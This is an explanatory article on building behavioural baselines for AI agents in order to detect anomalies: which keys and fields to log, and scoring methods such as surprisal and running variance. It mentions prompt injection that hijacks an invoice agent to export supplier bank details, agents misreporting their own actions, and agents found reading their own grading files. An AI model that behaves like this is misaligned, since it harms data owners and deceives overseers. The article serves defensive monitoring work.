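# Behavioural baselines for individual AI agents, and how to handle agents with no history

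## What a behavioural baseline is and why AI agents need their own

A behavioural baseline is a statistical record of what one user, program or device normally does on a computer system. Security software compares each new action with the record, so that people can investigate any that do not fit, and updates the record as activity arrives. Companies have long kept baselines for their employees' accounts. Some have recently begun keeping them for AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by calling on other software, such as a database, a mail server or a payment system.

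A hypothetical company runs 1,000 such agents, each making 200 requests a day. One of them processes supplier invoices. In 60 days it has made 12,000 requests, all to the same five tools, which read an invoice, find the purchase order, check the supplier's record, queue a payment and email a clerk. On day 61 it calls a sixth tool, which exports the whole supplier table, including bank details, to a file outside the accounting system.

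The agent's credentials are valid, and the permission check allows the call because the export tool is on the list of things the agent's account may do. The administrator who set up the agent gave it the same rights as everyone else in finance. The check doesn't consider the agent's past behaviour. A baseline records that behaviour, and the call stands out against it because the agent made no exports in 12,000 earlier requests. Simon Hunt, chief product officer of the security vendor Securonix, similarly argues that when an agent suddenly opens unfamiliar repositories or uses tools it rarely touches, its permissions are little help in deciding whether to investigate.

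The baseline does not show why the agent made the call, because different causes can produce the same request. A clerk may have asked for the export because the auditors are coming, or one of the invoices may have contained hidden text instructing the agent to copy the table, an attack called prompt injection.

The invoice agent is an *entity*, meaning anything that has its own baseline. An entity can be an AI agent, a user, a tool, a service account (a login for software), or a pair of these, such as an agent and a tool. The agent's *principal* is the finance clerk it works for and whose permissions it uses. A principal can also be an organisation. A *tool call* is a request to an outside function, including its arguments, which here are the name of the table and the destination of the file. A *run* is all the tool calls an agent makes while carrying out one task, such as clearing Tuesday's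 invoices. The *baseline* is the stored statistical summary of the entity's past behaviour, and a *novelty score* measures how poorly a new event fits that summary. The score measures unfamiliarity, not malice, so the auditors' export and the thief's export get the same score.

### From user profiles to agents

The idea goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Her premise was that someone who breaks into a system, or abuses it from the inside, will use it abnormally. A record of normal use might then help reveal an attack even if nobody has seen the method before. In Denning's model, the system keeps profiles of each user's activity, matches every entry in the audit log to the right profile, updates the profile, and reports any activity that does not fit.

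New users were a problem from the start. Denning described three ways to give them a profile: a security officer can create it by hand, the system can generate it when the account is created, or the system can generate it from a template when the user first uses a particular file or program. A profile created in any of these ways starts with no record of the user's past behaviour.

Researchers at SRI International later built working systems of this kind, with profiles for users, groups and remote computers. In *Detecting Unusual Program Behavior*, Anderson, Lunt and colleagues (1995) applied the statistical part of one such system to programs instead of people. This is perhaps the closer precedent for an agent baseline, although an ordinary program follows fixed code and an agent chooses many of its own steps.

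*Computer Intrusion* (Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment on how well per-user profiles detect masqueraders, people who use somebody else's account. The experiment used the first 15,000 commands recorded from each of about 70 UNIX users. Fifty users were chosen as targets, and stretches of the other 20 users' commands were spliced into their records. Each target's first 5,000 commands were left clean for building the profile, and the rest were divided into blocks of 100. The investigators had to identify which blocks came from a stranger without knowing where the splices were or how many there were. They had only the command names to work with, because privacy concerns ruled out collecting the arguments.

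One of the six methods, "uniqueness", rests on the observation that a command the user has never run is more suspicious if few other people run it either. Almost half of all the distinct commands in the training data belonged to a single user, though these made up only 3.0% of the commands actually run. The score of a block is

x = (1/n) · Σ W_k · (1 − U_k/U) · n_k

where n is the number of commands in the block, n_k is how often command k occurs in it, U is the number of users, and U_k is the number of users who have ever run k. The term in brackets is 0 for a command that everybody runs and close to 1 for a command that hardly anyone does. The weight W_k is 1 if the user's own training data does not contain the command. If it does, the weight is negative, and equals minus this user's share of everyone's use of it (adding up each user's relative frequencies). Familiar commands therefore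 pull the score down and unfamiliar, rare ones push it up.

Suppose 40 invoice agents at the invented company use the five familiar tools equally, and no other agents use them. Each familiar call then contributes −1/40 × (1 − 40/1,000), or −0.024, to an invoice agent's score. If 30 other agents use the export tool, the invoice agent's first export contributes 1 − 30/1,000, or 0.97, about forty times as much in the other direction. But the score is an average over the block, so one export in a day's block of 200 calls moves it only from −0.024 to about −0.019. The agent would have to make about 50 such calls that day to reach 0.2319, the alarm threshold Schonlau and colleagues used for their own data. A method suited to detecting an intruder who types hundreds of commands can miss one damaging call, which is a reason to score an agent's calls individually as well.

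In the experiment, the uniqueness method caught 39.4% of the contaminated blocks and raised a false alarm on 1.4% of the clean ones. Maxion and Townsend (2002), who worked on the same problem, singled this out as the study's best result for limiting false alarms. Another method, based on which command followed which, caught 69.3% of the contaminated blocks but raised false alarms on 6.7% of the clean ones. Four of the methods had a target false-alarm rate of 1%, and none of them met it. With false alarms held at 1%, most methods had found 15% to 30% of the intrusions after one block and still only about 40% to 50% after ten.

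These figures probably understate how well the methods would detect a real thief, who would probably behave more oddly than the test's intruders, who were ordinary users doing ordinary work. But the figures also make the alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice, because no company sees an intrusion in one block out of twenty. Masqueraders accounted for 4.74% of the data, or about 237 of 5,000 test blocks, so the uniqueness method would have produced roughly 93 correct alarms and 67 false ones. With rarer attacks, most of the same detector's alarms would be false. Schonlau and colleagues concluded that none of the methods could sensibly be the only means of detecting intrusions, and suggested combining them with others, such as matching known patterns of attack.

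Commercial products adopted the approach under the name user behaviour analytics. In 2015 the research firm Gartner coined the term user and entity behaviour analytics, or UEBA, for products that also profile devices, applications and servers. In 2025 and 2026 vendors extended these products to AI agents. TechRepublic's *AI Agents Are Creating Insider Security Threat Blind Spots, Research Finds* describes this as an attempt to extend the idea of the insider threat to non-human identities. MSSP Alert reports that Exabeam, one of these vendors, builds baselines for agents with the methodology it had refined on users over a decade. Securonix calls this extension AEBA, with "agent" in place of "user". These are vendors' accounts of their own products and can't replace a blind test like the one in 2001.

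### How agents differ from people

A method that works on people may not work unchanged on agents. Office workers' computer use tends to follow a strong daily cycle, so a login at three in the morning is informative. It means much less for an agent that starts whenever an invoice arrives, because some invoices come from distant time zones. An agent's activity may still have a rhythm, but it follows the timing of whatever triggers the agent.

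Agents also work in bursts. The invoice agent might make its 200 calls in five runs of 40, each lasting under two minutes, and do nothing for the rest of the day. An alert based on a clerk's normal number of calls per minute would go off five times a day. OpenText's *When AI agents go rogue*, a vendor's blog post, notes that agents generate more activity than any human reasonably could, while each workflow looks normal in isolation. Speed also matters to defenders because, as Hunt points out, an agent can explore the limits of its access rights much faster than any person could.

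Many agents have no account of their own. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) summarises data from the customers of Nudge Security, a vendor that tracks which AI tools companies use. Among organisations with any agents, the median had seven, and the agents often ran on the access grant or key of the employee who had set them up, so the logs show their actions as the employee's. A baseline built from such logs mixes the person's behaviour with the agents' and describes neither well. Analysts therefore need to work out who produced each log entry before they calculate any statistics. Security chiefs already treat employees and agents as related risks. In a survey by the security company Trellix, reported in Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026), 78% of 600 chief information security officers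 included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk.

What is normal for an agent depends heavily on its task. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* that an agent may have good reason to access a system that the person who assigned the task never opens. That person's history is therefore a poor substitute for the agent's. To judge such access, a security team may need to know the assignment and whose permissions the agent used.

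The largest difference is probably turnover. An employee stays for years, whereas a developer can replace an agent in an afternoon. A new model, rewritten instructions or an extra tool can also change how an agent behaves even if its name stays the same. Some agents exist for a single job. Pogorelec cites a software company's security chief who gave the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. Organisations had also paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), a vendor's press release about its own survey.

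Some differences may make the work easier. An agent with one narrow job may do fewer kinds of things than any clerk, and a company may run dozens of near-identical copies of it. Schonlau and colleagues remarked that unusual behaviour is generally easier to spot in a homogeneous community than in a diverse one, and 40 copies of an invoice agent form a very homogeneous community.

### What security teams say about their own baselines

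A November 2026 survey gives some idea of how far companies have got. It covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew. The security vendor Abnormal AI commissioned the survey. It sells behavioural baselines for every user, application and agent, according to its website, so it gains if companies believe they lack them.

Of these, 46% said they were "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents (Abnormal AI, 2026). *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) describes the same 46% as unable to establish safe baselines. Yet about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective, leaving about one in seven in between. While 76.2% kept baselines for user sign-ins, only about half did so for agents. But 43% expected agents to receive their largest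 investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years.

All of these answers are self-assessments. About 87% said that baselining in general was mostly or fully in operation at their organisation, and about 72% thought they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. That is hard to reconcile with the 46%, unless respondents were thinking of service accounts, which do predictable work such as running the same backup every night. Patricia Titus, Abnormal's field chief information security officer, told IT Brew that companies lack a good inventory of their agents and that current tools focus more on human behaviour. Both explanations are plausible, but Abnormal has a product to sell and both favour its interests. The survey is decent evidence that many teams feel unsure about agents, but it did not measure how well their baselines work.

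### Two difficulties

Even a team with a full inventory and clean logs would face two difficulties, and most technical work on baselines addresses one or the other.

Most novel actions are harmless. Hunt lists misuse and compromise among the possible causes of a deviation, but also configuration drift and legitimate changes in how people use the agent. Monitoring human users raises the same problem in a milder form. A healthcare security leader in Pogorelec's article described authorised users who log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A system that flags long absences will flag these people for doing their jobs. At the invented company, suppose each agent calls a tool that is new to it once every 20 days. That makes 50 first uses a day, or 1,500 in a 30-day month. If one of them is an attack, an analyst who investigates every first use will also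 investigate 1,499 harmless ones.

Alert counts from real companies show a similar but less extreme pattern. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related security alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. The figures are for AI-related alerts in general, not agent baselines in particular, so they are at best a rough guide to what a novelty detector would produce.

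The other difficulty is that new agents have no history. If the company replaces its invoice agent on a Monday, the replacement's first reading of an invoice is as unprecedented as its first export of the supplier table, and a baseline built only from its own past gives no reason to treat one as more suspicious than the other. With employees this problem passes as they build up a history, but a company that replaces its agents often will always have some new ones. Suppose the company's agents last 50 days on average and each needs ten days of activity before its baseline becomes reliable, a period that engineers call the *cold start*. To maintain 1,000 agents, the company must introduce 20 a day, and about 200 of them, one in five, will be in their cold start at any moment. Ignoring alerts from new agents would leave those 200 unwatched, while treating everything they do as suspicious would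 produce up to 40,000 alerts a day.

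## Choosing whose behaviour to model and what to record

Whether a replacement agent starts with no history depends partly on the baseline's *key*, the label under which the system stores past events and looks them up when a new one arrives. A replacement invoice agent has no history if the key is the individual agent, but it inherits its predecessor's history if the key is the job of processing invoices.

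### Comparing the keys

One tool call can update several baselines. When an invoice agent exports a supplier table, the system can add the call to the baseline for the agent, its current version, the clerk it works for, the export tool, the service account, or a pair such as agent and dataset.

The daily counts below are made up. Each clerk has four agents, and 100 finance agents share one service account. The invoice agent makes 200 calls a day, split equally among five tools that each reach a different dataset. Thirty other agents each call the export tool twice a day.

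| Key | Helps detect | Tends to miss | Calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's first use of a tool | Misuse that resembles its usual work | 200 |
| Agent and version | Departures from what this version does | Attacks soon after a release | 200, from zero at each release |
| Principal | Unusual activity across all of one clerk's agents | One agent's odd behaviour among the others' | 800 |
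| Tool | Arguments or result sizes that are odd for any caller | An ordinary call by the wrong agent | 60 for the export tool |
| Service account | Actions that none of the account's users takes | Anything that one of its users often does | 20,000 |
| Agent and dataset | First access to a dataset, or unusually large reads | A new tool used on familiar data in familiar amounts | 40 |

The export is new for the agent but routine for the export tool, which runs 60 times a day. It is also routine for the service account if the agents that normally export data share that account. For the pair of agent and supplier table, the access is routine because the agent checks suppliers' records all day, but the size of the result is unusual because the agent usually reads one row and has now copied the whole table.

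Baselines with narrow keys build up history slowly. If a baseline needs 2,000 calls to become reliable, the shared service account makes them in under three hours and a single agent in ten days. A pair of agent and dataset takes 50 days, which is as long as the average agent at the company lasts. A pair may need fewer calls because there is less variety to record, but it will still take longer. An agent with a new version every week would make only 1,400 calls under each version, so a baseline kept per version would never finish its cold start.

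A baseline with a narrower key can still be worth the extra time it takes to build. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The simulation included 200 people, 23 services and 26 types of attack. The baselines covered 16 kinds of behaviour, many of them pairs, such as a person and a device or a job and an outside address. Even so, every detection system that kept false alarms manageable missed bulk copying that showed up in only one log, such as a service reading a whole database table.

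Canale then added baselines for the rows each account read from each table at each hour of the day, and for the volume of each kind of copying between sites. These found 29 of the 39 cases the system had missed and raised no false alarms. A version that ignored the hour found 24. Both versions found 22 of the 25 bulk table reads, so the hour made a difference only for copying between sites, where nightly backups run at about 30 times the daytime volume. For agents that start whenever an invoice arrives, having separate baselines for each account and table may therefore matter more than having them for each hour. Canale designed the new baselines after seeing which attacks the system had missed, so the result shows that a known gap can be closed but doesn't show that the same baselines would catch other unexpected attacks.

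Baselines for pairs did much worse on real logs. Canale also ran them on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, collected while a team of testers acted as attackers. The baselines found 37% of the testers' 169 intrusions but raised about 32,000 false alarms a day, because people there often log in to machines they have never used before. When Canale kept only the highest-scoring alerts, allowing at most 100 false alarms a day, the baselines found none of the intrusions.

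### When one name covers many actors

A key works only if the name in the log refers to one actor, or to several that behave alike. In *Your UEBA is lying to you*, a post on the security vendor Elastic's blog, Huang and Paquette describe a username, "deploy", that exists on 200 servers. Twelve engineers and the automated system that releases the company's software all use it, so a baseline for "deploy" blends their habits. When analysts investigate an alert, they find that a different engineer has used the account in a slightly different way.

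The blend probably hides attacks too. Someone who steals the login can do anything that any of the 12 engineers or the release system often does, on any of the 200 servers, without looking unusual.

Adding the server's name to the key helps less than one might expect because, as Huang and Paquette point out, five engineers may still share the "deploy" account on a single web server. Some vendors instead accept only accounts from a central directory, such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra ID. A customer that has installed monitoring on its computers but has not connected a directory then sees no users on the dashboard.

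As a compromise, Elastic keeps both kinds of record but trusts them differently. It builds full baselines for directory accounts. It identifies accounts seen only on a particular machine by the username and the machine's permanent hardware number, rather than the computer's name, which people can change. It creates no machine-level record for names on a list of shared accounts, including "root" and "deploy". This avoids meaningless baselines but leaves those accounts unmonitored by this method, and shared accounts are attractive to thieves. Huang and Paquette report no measurements of how well the compromise works.

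Agents that run on an employee's access key create the same problem on a smaller scale. The cleanest fix is to give each agent its own credentials. If that isn't practical, the software that runs the agent can add an agent identifier to every log entry.

### When one actor has many names

The opposite error is to split one actor's history among several keys. Huang and Paquette's example is an employee with separate accounts in Okta, Entra ID and Active Directory. If one account shows a suspicious login and another is used to try to reach other machines, the two events may never appear together. Linking such accounts to one owner is called *identity resolution*.

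In one of Canale's tests, removing the table that linked devices to their owners barely changed the number of attacks the detectors found, but false alarms rose by 64%, from 31 to about 51 a day, because a person's laptop and account became two entities and both raised alerts. In another test, randomly deleting up to 30% of the identifiers in the logs raised the baselines' false alarms from 318 to 512 a day.

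This error is especially likely with agents because many run in temporary copies. *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection* (Hirschberg, 2026) describes the problem in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. Kubernetes runs each copy of a program in a *pod*, which it may delete and replace within minutes or hours. A baseline for each pod may need hours or days of observation, so most pods are gone before their baselines are ready.

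Hirschberg proposes attaching the baseline to the Deployment, the lasting description from which Kubernetes creates identical pods, together with the service account those pods use. Both outlast individual pods, so a new pod starts with the history of all earlier ones. Hirschberg gives no data on how much this improves detection, and is chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells a product that works this way.

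Sharing one key across a deployment builds a baseline much faster than giving each copy its own. Suppose the invented company starts a fresh copy of its invoice agent for every run of 40 calls. Its 40 invoice agents each make five runs a day, so it starts 200 copies a day, and none ever has more than 40 calls of history. Under one key for the whole deployment, the same work produces 8,000 calls a day, enough to reach the 2,000 calls needed for a baseline in about six hours. Even if the key combined deployment and version, and the version changed every week, the baseline would be ready on each version's first day.

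Pooling makes one misbehaving copy harder to see in the total. If one of the 40 agents doubles its reading, the deployment's volume rises by only 2.5%. The log should still record which copy made each call, so that a detector can compare one copy's volume with what a single copy normally reads. Pooling also assumes that the copies do similar work. A general-purpose assistant used by every department in a company may run from one deployment and still behave like a dozen different agents, which brings back the "deploy" problem.

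### Attributing calls made on someone's behalf

An agent's call often involves more than one party. Suppose the clerk asks the invoice agent to resolve a disputed bill, and the invoice agent starts a second agent, which reads the ledger. If the log records only the clerk's account, the clerk seems to have read the ledger. An investigator who finds only the second agent in the log can't tell who wanted the information.

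The record of the ledger call therefore needs to include the agent that made the call, the agent that started it, the principal at the top of the chain, and an identifier for the run that connects them. The system can then file the call under the helper, which chose to make it, and the starting of the helper under the invoice agent. An invoice agent that has never started a helper and suddenly starts 30 will stand out even if each helper does something ordinary. The clerk's own baseline should contain only what the clerk did personally. *agentnorm*, an open-source library for monitoring agents, likewise never pools human and agent histories, because people and agents use tools so differently.

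The principal's name also has to come from a source that the agent cannot change, such as the login system. The agentnorm documentation describes a failure in the IT-operations platform that the library came from. An agent working for one customer returned data about another customer's machines, because the language model could freely set the parameter that held the customer's name.

### What to record about each call

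Besides these identities, a useful record contains at least seven facts about the call itself. The values for the supplier export are invented.

| Field | Supplier export | What a detector can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Export table | Tools the agent has used before |
| Resource | Supplier table | Data the agent usually opens |
| Whose data | The company's suppliers | What the principal may see |
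| Result size | 18,000 rows | The usual single row |
| Outcome | Succeeded | The agent's usual share of failures |
| Time | 14:02:11 | The order and pace of the run |
| Version | 3.2 | Behaviour of the same version |

Resource names need the right level of detail. If the log stores the full name of every invoice file, almost every file the agent opens will look new. Canale dealt with this in one set of real logs by ignoring the digits in file names, so that two numbered invoices would count as the same kind of resource. But if the log records only "database", opening invoices looks the same as opening salaries.

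Result size can reveal a theft even when every other field looks normal. Hirschberg gives the example of an agent that usually reads 50 records an hour and suddenly reads 5,000 using the same permission. He would also record processor, memory and network use, and which of its available credentials the agent used.

Failed calls belong in the record because an agent under an attacker's control may attempt calls it isn't permitted to make. Suppose hidden text in an invoice makes the agent try the payroll table, the staff directory and an administrator's tool. The system refuses all three, and the agent then tries the supplier export, which works. A log of only successful calls would contain one odd event instead of four in a row. The agentnorm library also records a call that never finishes as a failure, since a run that stops during a tool call may be a sign of trouble.

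This detail creates a privacy risk because the log may contain customers' names or bank details. If the system replaces each name with a fixed code, or hash, a detector can still detect a payment to a new recipient. But the codes hide similarities, such as two files being in the same folder, so the system should work out any broader category before it replaces the name.

### Scoring calls and scoring runs

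A detector can score each call as it arrives or score the whole run when it ends. Scoring each call is faster, which matters when an action is hard to undo. The invoice agent's runs last under two minutes, but a score at the end comes too late to stop a payment or export made at the beginning. Scoring calls individually also avoids the averaging that hid the export under the uniqueness method.

Some attacks consist entirely of familiar calls, though. An agent may read supplier records dozens of times a day, so you can only tell that it has read every supplier's record in alphabetical order by looking at the whole run. For this reason, agentnorm scores runs, with separate checks for large results, unusual sequences, access to another customer's data, unfamiliar tools and an unusual number of calls.

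In one test, the library's developers added three extra copies of ordinary calls to each of 2,400 simulated runs. The library flagged 98.7% of the altered runs and 0.7% of the originals. A detector that judged each call without its context would have had little evidence of an anomaly, because the agent routinely made calls like these. The agents, their data and the anomalies were synthetic, so real attacks would probably be harder to find.

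Looking at sequences can also produce many false alarms. Canale tested a model that flagged any event that was not among the ten most likely to follow the previous two. It detected 58% of attacks but raised about 14,000 false alarms a day. A company will probably want both kinds of score, with call scores for actions that it must stop quickly and run scores for patterns that take several calls to appear.

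### What an agent's own log leaves out

All these scores depend on a complete log. An agent's own log usually has one entry for each action, but one action can set off many others. If the agent runs a script that reads a private key and uploads it, the log may contain only the command that started the script. An agent under an attacker's control may also give a misleading account of what it did.

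*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) instead records agents from outside, using a tool that runs each agent in an isolated virtual machine. The tool records *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. It also records network traffic, and it covers every program the agent starts. In one run, a single entry in the agent's own log corresponded to 35 connections to an external database of publications.

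AgentSpy reduces each run to three lists with counts: the commands it executed, the files it read or wrote, and the hosts it contacted. It then compares two runs by the share of activity that each item accounts for. For any one list, the similarity of runs a and b is

sim(a, b) = Σ min(p_a(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(p_a(r), p_b(r))

where p_a(r) is item r's share of the list in run a, and the sums cover every item that appears in either run. The overall similarity is the average over the three lists. Suppose one invoice run divides its file accesses equally between invoices and purchase orders, while another spends 40% on each and 20% on a supplier file. The similarity of their file lists is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0) / (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2), or 0.67. A run that read the usual files ten times as often in the usual proportions would score 1, so this measure can't replace a record of volume.

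Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times with each of three language models. In 92.2% of comparisons, runs of the same task were more similar to each other than runs in a set that included another task. This was a fairly easy test, because the other task was always the one whose instructions differed most. An attack in the middle of an ordinary task might change the lists much less.

The recordings revealed behaviour that ordinary tests had missed. All three runs passed the tests in 88 combinations of task and model. Two of the researchers found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of these combinations (18%). In six of those 16, the agent had read the files used to grade its work.

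A separate experiment used malicious scripts hidden in the instructions that developers supply to agents. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of them, with no false alarms in the 32 runs where no attack took place. All four misses involved a script that added an attacker's address to the settings of Git, a tool for managing code, without leaving the folder where the agent was allowed to work. AgentSpy detected the other 14 attacks with fixed rules, such as a ban on reading private keys, so the result shows that the recordings are useful but provides little evidence about baselines. A baseline might have flagged the change to Git's settings, but the experiment did not test one.

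The researchers found no significant slowdown from the recording, although with ten runs in each condition they could have detected only a large one. When an agent uses a tool on somebody else's server, the system calls on the agent's own machine show the connection but usually not which table the tool opened. The agent's log, or preferably the tool's, has to record the table, along with the principal and the task.

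### A proposed common format

Monitoring products may record all this in different formats, which makes it hard to move an agent's history between them. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), an internet draft published in April, proposes a common format. Securonix uses the same initials for a different phrase.

Each event in the draft has ten mandatory fields: the version of the format, an event identifier, the agent, the environment it runs in, the time, a running number, a hash of the agent's previous event, the event's type, its category, and a *payload* with the details. The draft's example is a payment, and its payload gives the tool, the amount, a coded recipient, the duration and the outcome. Every event also carries a digital signature. The running number and the hash link the events into a chain, so deleting or altering one leaves a visible break.

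These fields protect the log better than they describe behaviour. A system could follow the format without recording the principal, the run or the result size. Separate events record new versions and the starting of helper agents, whose permissions must not exceed those of the agent that started them. The signatures can't show that the log is complete, because an unrecorded action leaves no gap in the numbering. *AEBA*, a post on the developer site DEV that promotes the format, says that an agent process usually observes and signs its own behaviour. Bühler and colleagues found this kind of log inadequate.

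The draft also lets organisations exchange baselines, so that an agent's history is available in each environment where it works. A recognised authority signs a list of the members of each peer group, meaning a set of agents that should behave alike. The list also gives the group's purpose and the dates for which it is valid. The signature is meant to stop an agent from claiming membership of a group with a looser baseline. But the list names individual agents, so the invented company would have to add 20 new agents to its lists every day. The April draft also leaves out the exact format of a baseline record, which two organisations would need before they could rely on each other's baselines.

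AEBA is one author's proposal, not a standard. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Its website listed Sharif's draft as an individual submission with no intended status as a published specification. Drafts expire after six months unless renewed, and Sharif's revision of 26 August 2026 runs until 27 February 2027. Another draft, *AI Security Events* (2025), proposes its own vocabulary for agents' security logs.

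## Updating the baseline and scoring each event as it arrives

A monitoring system can't reread an agent's whole history for every new call, so it relies on the summary in the baseline. When the history is short, the system has to score each call before adding it to the summary. Otherwise, it would compare the supplier export with a summary that already includes that export. The models below differ mainly in what the summary contains.

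### Sets of things seen

The simplest summary is a list of everything the entity has used before, such as tools, tables or email recipients, perhaps with the date of first use. A new call gets a first-seen flag if its tool is not on the list. Each check takes one lookup, and memory use grows only with the number of different items, which for the invoice agent is five tools.

Aegis' *Anomaly Detection*, the documentation of a library that checks agents' actions against a policy, describes a profile of this kind. The library counts each agent's types of action and their targets, and flags any that are new to that agent. If an agent has no profile, the library reports no anomaly. But the agent's first recorded action creates a profile, so the library would apparently flag each of the next four tools a new invoice agent used. By default, it also flags more than ten actions in 60 seconds, so it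 would flag every ordinary run of the invoice agent, which makes 40 calls in under two minutes.

A team can predict how often harmless novelty will set off first-seen flags. The method, as Skorski (2021) recounts in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, goes back to the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It estimates the probability that the next event will be new as

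P(new) = N₁ / n

where n is the number of events so far and N₁ is the number of items seen exactly once. The reasoning is that if you removed one past event at random and then replayed it, it would look new only if its item appeared nowhere else in the record.

Suppose one of the company's research agents has made 400 calls to websites, and 12 of the sites appear exactly once. The estimate is that 12/400, or about 3%, of its future calls will go to sites not yet in the record. At 200 calls a day, that is about six calls, and slightly fewer flags if the agent returns to a new site on the same day. A thousand such agents would raise nearly 6,000 flags a day, so flagging new sites is useless as an alert by itself. But the team can compare the estimate with what each agent does. If this agent opens 30 new sites in one day instead of about six, the excess is worth checking even if each site seems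 harmless.

The formula assumes that events are independent, which agents' calls often aren't. Suppose an agent handles a different customer's folder in each run of 40 calls. After ten runs, it has opened ten folders 40 times each. No folder appears exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new folder is zero, even though the next run will open one. Counting each folder once per run fixes this. All ten folders then appear in exactly one run, so the estimate for the next run is 10/10.

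An estimate of zero can also mislead when the calls are independent. The invoice agent has no singletons among its 12,000 calls, so the formula puts its chance of using a new tool at zero. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) shows that a confidence interval built on this estimate can shrink to the single value zero, which makes the prediction look certain. A rough alternative is to find the highest rate of new tools that would still be plausible after 12,000 calls with none. If the rate were 3 in 12,000, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. At 200 calls a day, that rate would produce one new tool every 20 days. More data does not always solve the problem. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator of the unseen share becomes accurate for every possible distribution, however large the sample.

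A first-seen flag can also carry a weight. Three older network intrusion detectors described in *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection Based on Packet Bytes* score a new value as

score = t · n / r

where t is the time since the last new value, n is the number of observations and r is the number of different values seen. For the invoice agent, which last used a new tool 60 days ago, the export scores 60 × 12,000 / 5, or 144,000. Now take a research agent that has opened 600 sites in 12,000 calls and found its last new one a tenth of a day ago. Its next new site scores 2.

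Because t restarts after each novelty, a burst of new activity produces one high score instead of dozens. This suits agents, which work in bursts, but an attacker could exploit it. If a hijacked invoice agent first called a harmless tool it had never used, an export one minute later would score only about 1.4.

### Decayed counts and surprisal

A set makes no distinction between a tool that the agent used once in January and one that it uses every day. Counts do, and a *decayed* count also gives less weight to older use. The system stores the count c and the time of its last update. When the next call arrives, after an interval Δ, it calculates

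c ← c · 2^(−Δ/h) + 1

where h is the half-life. This takes one multiplication and one addition, and the system can leave the count alone while the tool is idle.

With a half-life of 14 days, a count loses about 4.8% each day. If an agent calls a tool 50 times a day and the system updates the count once a day, the count levels off near 1,035, where the daily loss equals the 50 new calls. If the agent stops using the tool, the count falls to about 517 after two weeks and 32 after ten weeks. The right half-life depends on how quickly legitimate behaviour changes.

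To score a call, the system turns the counts into a probability and takes the surprisal:

p = (c + α) / (N + α·K)

surprisal = −log₂ p

N is the sum of the agent's decayed counts and K is the number of tools it could call. The small constant α stops unseen tools from getting a probability of zero, which would make their surprisal infinite. Each extra bit of surprisal means the baseline assigns the call half the probability.

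At 40 calls a day to each of its five tools, the invoice agent's counts settle at 828 each, or 4,140 in total. Suppose it could call 50 tools and α is 1. A familiar call has a probability of 829/4,190 and scores 2.3 bits, while the export has a probability of 1/4,190 and scores 12.0 bits. If the team sets α to 0.1, the export scores 15.3 bits, although the agent's history is the same. The score of an unseen item therefore depends partly on the team's choice of α. Evidence from the agent's peer group can supply a better probability than a constant.

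Surprisal also depends on how varied the agent's work is. If an agent serves 1,000 customers equally often, each customer gets a surprisal of about 10 bits, so every ordinary call scores nearly as high as the invoice agent's export. Subtracting the agent's average surprisal from each new score makes scores easier to compare across agents.

Adding up the surprisals of a call's fields, such as its tool and its table, is correct only if the fields are independent. If the export tool is the agent's only route to a certain table, for example, the sum counts the same oddity twice. The system should instead calculate the table's probability given the tool.

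Surprisal depends on shares, so it does not measure volume. A second set of counts with a much shorter half-life can reveal a sudden jump in volume. NIDES, an early intrusion detector, similarly flagged differences between short-term and long-term behaviour, according to *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection Based on Packet Bytes*.

### Running mean and variance

Counts don't suit quantities such as the number of rows in a result or the duration of a call. For these, the system can keep an average and a measure of spread. B. P. Welford published a way of doing this in 1962 that needs only three stored numbers: the number of values n, their mean m, and the sum S of squared distances from the mean. For each new value x:

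n ← n + 1
d = x − m
m ← m + d/n
S ← S + d · (x − m), using the new m

The variance is S/(n − 1), and the standard deviation is its square root. The score is the new value's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose an agent's first four results contain 10, 12, 11 and 13 rows. After each result, the mean is 10, 11, 11 and 11.5, and S, the sum of squared deviations from the mean, is 0, 2, 2 and 5. The standard deviation after the fourth result is √(5/3), or about 1.29. If the fifth result has 30 rows, it is 18.5 rows above the mean, or about 14 standard deviations.

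Four observations give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the estimate were exact, a result 14 standard deviations out would essentially never happen. But even if result sizes follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.8, which would put the new result between 4 and 25 standard deviations out. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom allows for this uncertainty and gives a result this extreme a probability of about one in 1,000. If a system judged each of an agent's 200 daily calls against only four earlier values, a result this extreme would occur about every five days.

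Products guard against this by waiting for more observations before scoring. InfluxData's *River anomaly detector plugin*, an add-on for a database of timed measurements, gives no scores until it has ten observations of a series, and by default flags values more than five standard deviations from the mean. Ten observations are better than four, but the true standard deviation could still be almost twice the estimate. The plugin also uses a decayed mean and variance with a default fading factor of 0.3. In the usual formula, 0.3 is the weight of the newest value, so a value's weight halves after about two more observations. Unless the user or the plugin's automatic tuning changes this setting, the estimate effectively depends on only about the last six values, however long the series runs.

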